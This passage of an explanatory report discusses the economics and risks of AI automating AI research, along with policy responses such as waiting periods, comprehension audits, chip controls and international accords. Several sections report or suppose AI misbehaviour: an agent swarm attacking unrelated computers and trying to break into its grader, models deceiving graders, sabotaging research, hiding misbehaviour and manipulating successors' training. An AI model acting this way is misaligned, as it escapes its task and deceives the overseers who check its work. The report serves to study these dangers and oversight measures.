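All of these proposals would share the gains within one country. An American fund would pay nothing to someone in Manila whose call centre closed because American companies had switched to AI. Countries that export office work could lose income even as the world got richer, and most of the profits could go to the countries whose citizens own the chips and models. Most of the new computing power is in the United States, although foreigners also own shares in American companies.

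Poor countries would still benefit from cheap medical advice, teaching and software. More of their people do manual work, so AI without robots would replace fewer of their workers. They could also catch up faster if AI helped them copy methods that work elsewhere. But AI can't make up for the lack of roads, machines and reliable electricity in many of these countries, and an AI boom in rich countries could make this infrastructure and equipment more expensive to finance.

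In the podcast episode *Dylan Patel* (2026), Dwarkesh Patel and Dylan Patel debate whether more than $10 trillion of AI investment by the end of the decade could raise interest rates enough to bankrupt countries that gain little from AI. If a government's debt equals its country's annual GDP, refinancing all of it at rates 3 percentage points higher adds 3 percent of GDP to its yearly interest payments. The government can easily afford this if its economy is also growing by 10 percent a year. If the boom is happening elsewhere and its own growth stays at 2 percent, it has to raise taxes or cut spending to pay the extra interest.

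## Dangers of a fast loop and ways to slow or steer it

Governments can compensate people for income lost to a fast loop, but they may not be able to undo some of its other effects, such as uncontrolled AI systems or a company too powerful to challenge. The main arguments for expecting such effects rest on different premises, and some don't depend on growth accelerating.

### Less time to find and correct faults

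Developers often discover a fault in an AI system only after people have used it for a while. If AI improves faster, systems will become more capable before developers fix the fault. Ord points out that larger jumps between releases would also take away society's chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives a recent example involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A swarm of AI agents attacked computers unrelated to its task and tried to break into the system that graded it. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. This is one executive's guess, and it assumes nobody corrects the fault in the meantime.

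The best reply is that AI speeds up safety research too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that AI agents leave extensive logs of their work, and that companies can watch them continuously in a way human employees would not accept. AI could also do much of the checking. However, safety is harder to measure than capability, especially if systems hide their misbehaviour, so safety research may be harder to speed up.

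Even if AI sped up safety and capabilities research equally, safety would still fall behind, because some safety work takes a fixed amount of time. Suppose fixing a fault takes three months of research and three months of watching the repaired system in use. If AI makes all research four times as fast, the fix takes 3.75 months instead of 6, but in that time capabilities advance as much as they used to in 15 months. Similarly, during the two years it might take to pass a law, capabilities would advance as much as they used to in eight years.

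Human attention is another step that doesn't speed up. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) studied public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183 percent. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 percent of their earlier level for code with signs of AI use, and to 46 percent for other code. This is roughly what one would see if reviewers wrote as many comments as before for nearly three times as much code. Leading AI companies may review their private code more carefully, but an OpenAI researcher quoted in the paper admits to barely looking at raw code any more.

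### Flaws that pass from one AI to the next

An AI company can use its current model to write training code, produce training data and grade the next model's answers. If the current model has a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to deceive its graders, the next model may learn it and pass it on. A model might also pass on a flaw deliberately. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) warns that AI systems used throughout an AI company could manipulate the training of their successors and the evidence about whether those successors are safe.

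AI already does enough of this work for the concern to be practical. According to Bodkin and colleagues, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's research and development by August 2026. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a general request, under the supervision of a person who approves the result but doesn't have to understand it.

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues showed in 2025 that a trait can pass from one AI model to another through data that look harmless. They gave one model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same or nearly the same base model, so it may be weaker between model generations that companies train separately.

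If models pass flaws on to their successors, a single undetected flaw can persist in every later model. Suppose 5 percent of new models acquire a serious flaw and tests catch four-fifths of those flaws. Only 1 new model in 100 then has an undetected flaw, but over 20 generations the chance that at least one does is 18 percent. The true figure would be higher if a flawed model also helped to test its successors.

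The strongest reply applies when an AI deliberately tries to pass its goals to its successor. To do so, it must know how to give a model goals reliably, which human developers don't yet know how to do, so it might have its own reasons to avoid building something smarter. Companies can also train each model largely from scratch and have older models, with longer records of good behaviour, check the new ones. These measures also help against accidental flaws, unless the old and new models share a blind spot.

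### A small lead that becomes a lasting one

Suppose two companies follow the same path three months apart. If AI capability doubles every year, the leader is always 19 percent ahead, but if growth is hyperbolic, its percentage lead widens. For the hyperbolic case, the table assumes that the growth rate is proportional to capability and that the leader's growth equation reaches infinity after four years.

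| Time since the start | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.13 times |
| 3 years | 1.25 times |
| 3 years 9 months | 2 times |
| 18 days before the singularity | 6 times |

A company or government that was briefly far ahead might use that time to disable its rivals, buy up scarce resources or make itself impossible to remove. The argument therefore holds only if the gap widens, the leader can turn better AI into power before the follower catches up, and nobody stops it.

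All three are open to doubt. Followers can hire the leader's staff, steal its models or train on their outputs. Turning software into military or industrial power requires factories, which take years to build. Each turn of a real loop also takes some minimum time. If no doubling can take less than three months, a three-month lead can never amount to more than a factor of two. If the minimum were two weeks, the same lead could amount to a factor of about 90.

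Power could also become concentrated inside a company, even one with no lead over its rivals. Chan and colleagues warn that if AI replaces most researchers, a handful of people could decide whether to develop dangerous capabilities. Today, an executive depends on hundreds of employees who could refuse, resign or talk to a journalist.

### Losing influence without any accident

In "Gradual Disempowerment" (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose influence over governments, companies and cultures even if no AI is disloyal and no one seizes power. These institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. If AI can fill these roles, institutions that neglect people may do as well as those that serve them, or better. The losses of influence reinforce one another, because people who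 lose economic importance also find it harder to defend their interests through politics.

Oil-rich states provide some evidence. A government that lives on oil revenue depends less on its citizens' work and taxes, and many such governments are unaccountable. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it remained one. This suggests that citizens can keep power even when their government depends less on their work, if their institutions are strong before the money arrives.

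People could also still vote and own property after they stopped working. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) emphasises that handing decisions to AI isn't disempowerment as long as people can take them back. The handover becomes permanent only when people have no realistic way to reverse it. This loss of control can be hard to notice in time, because each decision to rely on AI can be sensible and the ability to reverse them all may disappear without anyone choosing to give it up.

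This process needs AI to take over most of the work that gives people bargaining power, which could take 50 years and doesn't require an intelligence explosion or even unusually fast growth. A flaw can also pass through 20 generations of AI at any pace. The argument from speed requires faster progress, but the progress doesn't have to sustain itself. Only the danger of a lasting lead depends heavily on a self-sustaining acceleration. The estimate by Cunningham and colleagues that the loop is still too weak to sustain itself is therefore reassuring about a lasting lead but has little bearing on the other dangers.

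### Weak links and damage

Slow economic growth wouldn't guarantee safety, because the weak links that delay AI's benefits could speed up the harm. An AI that is superhuman only at programming might add little to output, but Jones points out that somebody could use it to hack a virology laboratory.

The earlier formula with two equally important tasks and an elasticity of 0.5 shows how lopsided this is. Making one task ten times as productive raises output by 82 percent, which doesn't quite double it. Cutting that task's productivity to a tenth lowers output by 82 percent, a much larger change because it leaves less than a fifth of the original output.

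Defenders can use the same AI. Anthropic found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems in the autumn of 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Whether defenders win depends on how fast organisations install the fixes, and a hospital or a water company has fewer engineers than Anthropic to do this work.

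### Weighing growth against extinction

Some economists have tried to calculate how much risk faster growth is worth. In "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024), Charles Jones imagines an AI that raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance each year of killing everyone. People can stop using it at any time and keep what they have gained, and Jones asks how long they should continue.

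Jones starts from evidence that people value a year of life at about six times their yearly consumption. Another year of AI brings a gain worth 0.1 years of consumption, but the risk to life is equivalent to losing 1 percent of the value of a year of life. At first that loss is 0.01 × 6, or 0.06 years of consumption, which is less than the gain, so people should keep using AI. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the loss then equals the gain.

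How soon that happens depends on γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before.

| γ | When to stop | Consumption by then | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 1.6 times | 4% |
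| 3 | 2.4 years | 1.3 times | 2% |

Raising γ from 1 to 2, both values that economists commonly use, cuts the acceptable risk from a third to about a twenty-fifth. When γ is above 1, wellbeing also has a ceiling. With γ at 2 and the same starting value of life, people would accept a one-time risk of up to 13 percent to become ten times as rich and only 14 percent to become infinitely rich, so explosive growth is hardly worth more risk than a single large gain.

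Jones finds that people should accept considerably more risk if AI also helps them live longer. They are then risking death for a chance of longer life, and extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

The example assumes that stopping is perfectly safe. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell challenge this in "Existential Risk and Growth" (2024). Nuclear weapons and engineered viruses already exist, so an economy that stopped growing would still face those dangers every year. Growth can bring better defences, and richer people are willing to spend more on safety. In their model, risk rises at first and later falls, so faster growth can lower the total risk by shortening the dangerous period.

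Suppose this period carries a risk of 0.1 percent a year and lasts 100 years at the present pace. The total risk is then 9.5 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, the period lasts 50 years and the total risk falls to 4.9 percent.

Aschenbrenner and Trammell's argument works for dangers that depend on how long people live with a technology, but not for dangers that come from introducing one. If each new generation of AI brings its own risk, going through the generations twice as fast leaves the total risk unchanged, or raises it if haste makes each step less careful. Inherited flaws and uncorrected faults are mostly dangers of this second kind. The argument is therefore a good reason not to stop technology in general, but a weak reason to hurry the automation of AI research.

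### Slowing automated AI research

The most direct way to intervene is to restrict the use of AI to build better AI. Ord lists possible restrictions, including careful monitoring, monthly speed limits, pauses at set levels of capability and bans on certain methods.

AI companies have set thresholds for when automated research becomes dangerous enough to need extra precautions. Anthropic's policy of July 2026 has two tests, and meeting either is enough:

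- Its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further.

Doubling here means making two years' progress in one. If the computing power used for training and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, together they produce a ninefold gain, so reaching the threshold would take an 81-fold gain in a year. Making researchers twice as productive might not be enough. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework set its highest threshold well above this, at either progress five times as fast as in 2024 for several months or an AI that surpasses human research scientists.

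METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times. That is close to the threshold in Anthropic's second test and far from the one in OpenAI's. But METR may not have measured exactly what Anthropic's policy describes, which is a comparison with the fastest progress made without much help from AI over at least three generations of models. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR had objected that the company had overlooked how much research could speed up before full automation.

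Reaching the threshold would not oblige Anthropic to stop. Its earlier policy promised to keep the risk from its models acceptably low whatever its competitors did, which implied pausing if it couldn't. In February, Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy with one that separates what the company will do alone, such as logging all critical development work and publishing risk reports, from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It justifies the change by arguing that if careful developers pause and careless ones continue, the careless ones set the pace. This is a serious argument, but any company that preferred not to pause could make it too.

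#### Waiting periods

In November, Anthropic adopted a short waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, the company will wait 14 days before using it to make future models more capable. Amodei (2026) recommends that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* also proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, evaluators working inside companies, limits on self-improvement and a controlled pace for the whole frontier.

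A waiting period lengthens the generation time, which largely determines how explosive a loop can become. Training a leading model has taken about three months, so adding 14 days makes each generation about 15 percent longer, and adding 90 days roughly doubles it. The length of the wait would matter much more if training became very fast. If training took no time and each generation doubled AI's capability, a 14-day wait would allow 26 doublings a year, or growth of about 67 million-fold, while a 90-day wait would allow only four, or 16-fold growth. Neither wait would stop older models from continuing the research in the meantime.

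Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the waiting periods Anthropic offers hopelessly inadequate. He compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 when the only sensible thing is to stop. Even if it takes six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level, as he assumes, the waiting periods would add only 84 days in total.

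Anthropic also delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January 2027, and moved more than 100 employees to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). For the next model, this delay adds three times as much time as the waiting period, but its length matters less than what the company learns from it.

#### Measuring automation

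Speed limits require some way to tell how fast the loop is turning. Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures, including:

- how much of their time researchers spend checking AI's work
- what share of research spending goes to computing instead of people
- what AI may do without anyone's approval
- how often AI systems try to sabotage research or hide misbehaviour
- how many deliberate sabotage attempts the company's monitoring catches in tests

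No single number is enough to estimate the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. A fall in the number of researchers at an AI company, for example, might mean that AI has replaced them or that the company has run short of money. But if AI makes more of the important decisions while defects in its work become more common, oversight is probably failing. Companies could report sensitive figures to governments in confidence.

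Anthropic and OpenAI already publish some measures of automation, but neither has proposed a level at which those measures would trigger limits, as Bodkin and colleagues point out. Bodkin's group suggests a more concrete rule, under which independent auditors would pick a piece of research and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI's help. If nobody could, work that depended on it would stop until somebody did.

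Nobody has tried these audits at a leading AI company. A pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and have a 90 percent chance of finding at least one failure if a tenth of all work would fail an audit. A company can understand every part of a system and still build something dangerous. But the rule would limit the pace of research to how fast people can learn what their AI has done, which would give the loop a minimum generation time that doesn't shrink as AI improves.

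### Limiting chips and power

Chips are easier to control than algorithms because they are physical objects and only a few companies can make the best ones. Governments can license their export, count them, inspect data centres and delay permits for new power stations.

The United States has relied mainly on export controls. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 extends them to data centres abroad that supply a lot of computing to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explained that month. Chinese laboratories had used such data centres to get access to Nvidia chips without importing them. The Business Times reported in November that Moonshot, a Chinese laboratory, expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost that access completely. If the forecast is right, restricting access to chips can slow a developer considerably.

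These controls slow one country's companies and leave the others free to continue, so they affect who leads more than how fast the frontier moves. They could widen a lead, which is good or bad depending on who has it and how they use it. Chip limits also work less well against the software loop, which can continue on chips that companies already own. A cap on the computing a company may use for capabilities research would address this, and Bodkin and colleagues list such a cap among recent proposals. To enforce it, inspectors would have to distinguish capabilities research from safety research and ordinary customer use, which all run on the same machines.

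### Rules for deployment and ownership

Governments can also restrict where people use AI. They could require tests before a company sells a model, or require human control of power grids, payment systems and weapons. Such rules would protect vulnerable systems and preserve some of the roles that give people influence. Restricting sales would also reduce the revenue that pays for more chips.

Rules that apply only when a model is released would come too late to do much about research inside AI companies. Bodkin and colleagues note that recent serious incidents involved models that companies had not released to the public.

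The American government has so far preferred voluntary measures. In September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the accord's terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves".

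Ownership rules address a lasting lead and gradual disempowerment more directly. Laws could prevent AI from owning property, give the public shares in AI companies (which would also spread the income) and stop any one person from controlling the most capable systems. Anthropic recommends technical controls that would stop even a company's chief executive from getting around the limits on how staff may use its AI. These controls would make a secret takeover harder if someone outside the company could check them.

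Timing matters more for these rules than for others. A parliament can tax or break up a company that depends on workers, customers and the courts, but it may be unable to once the company's AI runs the parliament's own services.

### Agreements between countries

Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic supported a pause on AI development, but only if several leading laboratories in several countries stopped under the same conditions. The laboratories would also need a credible way to show that they had slowed, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to control the pace of automated research through international coordination. IFP, an American policy institute, recommends that the United States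 and China jointly write guidelines for rapid gains in AI capability and prepare ways to verify them. The two governments have already set up a hotline for reporting incidents.

On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham made a broader proposal, calling on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In "We need to draw a line in the sand", the Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The proposal addresses gradual disempowerment more directly than most company policies do. But a principle of human control is easy to sign, and a company could claim to follow it even if its staff approve work they don't understand. The compact's effect on the speed of the loop will depend on what the independent checkers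 are allowed to see and whether they can stop anything.

### The case against slowing

Slowing the loop can also do harm by delaying its benefits. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that AI able to build itself could do enormous good in science and healthcare, and even a short delay in medicine can matter. Amodei's father, for example, died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

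The method in Jones's example can be used to estimate roughly how much harm a delay would do. Suppose AI would make everyone ten times as rich, γ is 1 and people have 40 years left to live on average. Delaying those riches by a year is about as bad as a 0.7 percent chance of extinction, counting only people now alive. Roughly 0.7 percent of the world's population also dies each year. If AI would prevent all of those deaths, a year's delay is worth accepting only if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 1.4 percentage points. These are generous assumptions about AI, and counting future generations would lower this threshold a great deal.

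Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether waiting a year would lower the risk by that much. On these figures, someone who puts the total risk below 1 percent should oppose the delay. Amodei believes an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He also thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. By the same reasoning, extra time now is valuable only if researchers can use it to study current models.

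Another objection is that rivals would continue. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician quoted by Scientific American, sees "zero chance" of a slowdown, even among American companies. Amodei considers a complete pause both infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. But a company that is six months ahead of its nearest rival can spend up to six months on safety without falling behind. Gibson (2026) reports in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the leaders of several of the largest AI companies had also joined the call by mid-September, though their support requires little of them until they have to delay a product.

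According to The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*, David Sacks, an investor who informally advises President Trump, has accused Anthropic's leaders of pursuing regulatory capture, which here would mean using regulation to hold back competitors. Costly audits would indeed burden a small company more than a large one, but governments could reduce this problem by applying the rules only to developers with enormous amounts of computing power. A company can also profit from a rule that makes everyone safer, so its motive doesn't determine whether the rule is good.

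A badly designed pause could make the eventual acceleration more abrupt. If companies stopped training for two years but kept buying chips fast enough to multiply their computing power by 2.5 each year, as they have recently, they would resume with about six times as much. Slowing research and chip-building together would avoid most of that jump but would also delay more of the benefits.
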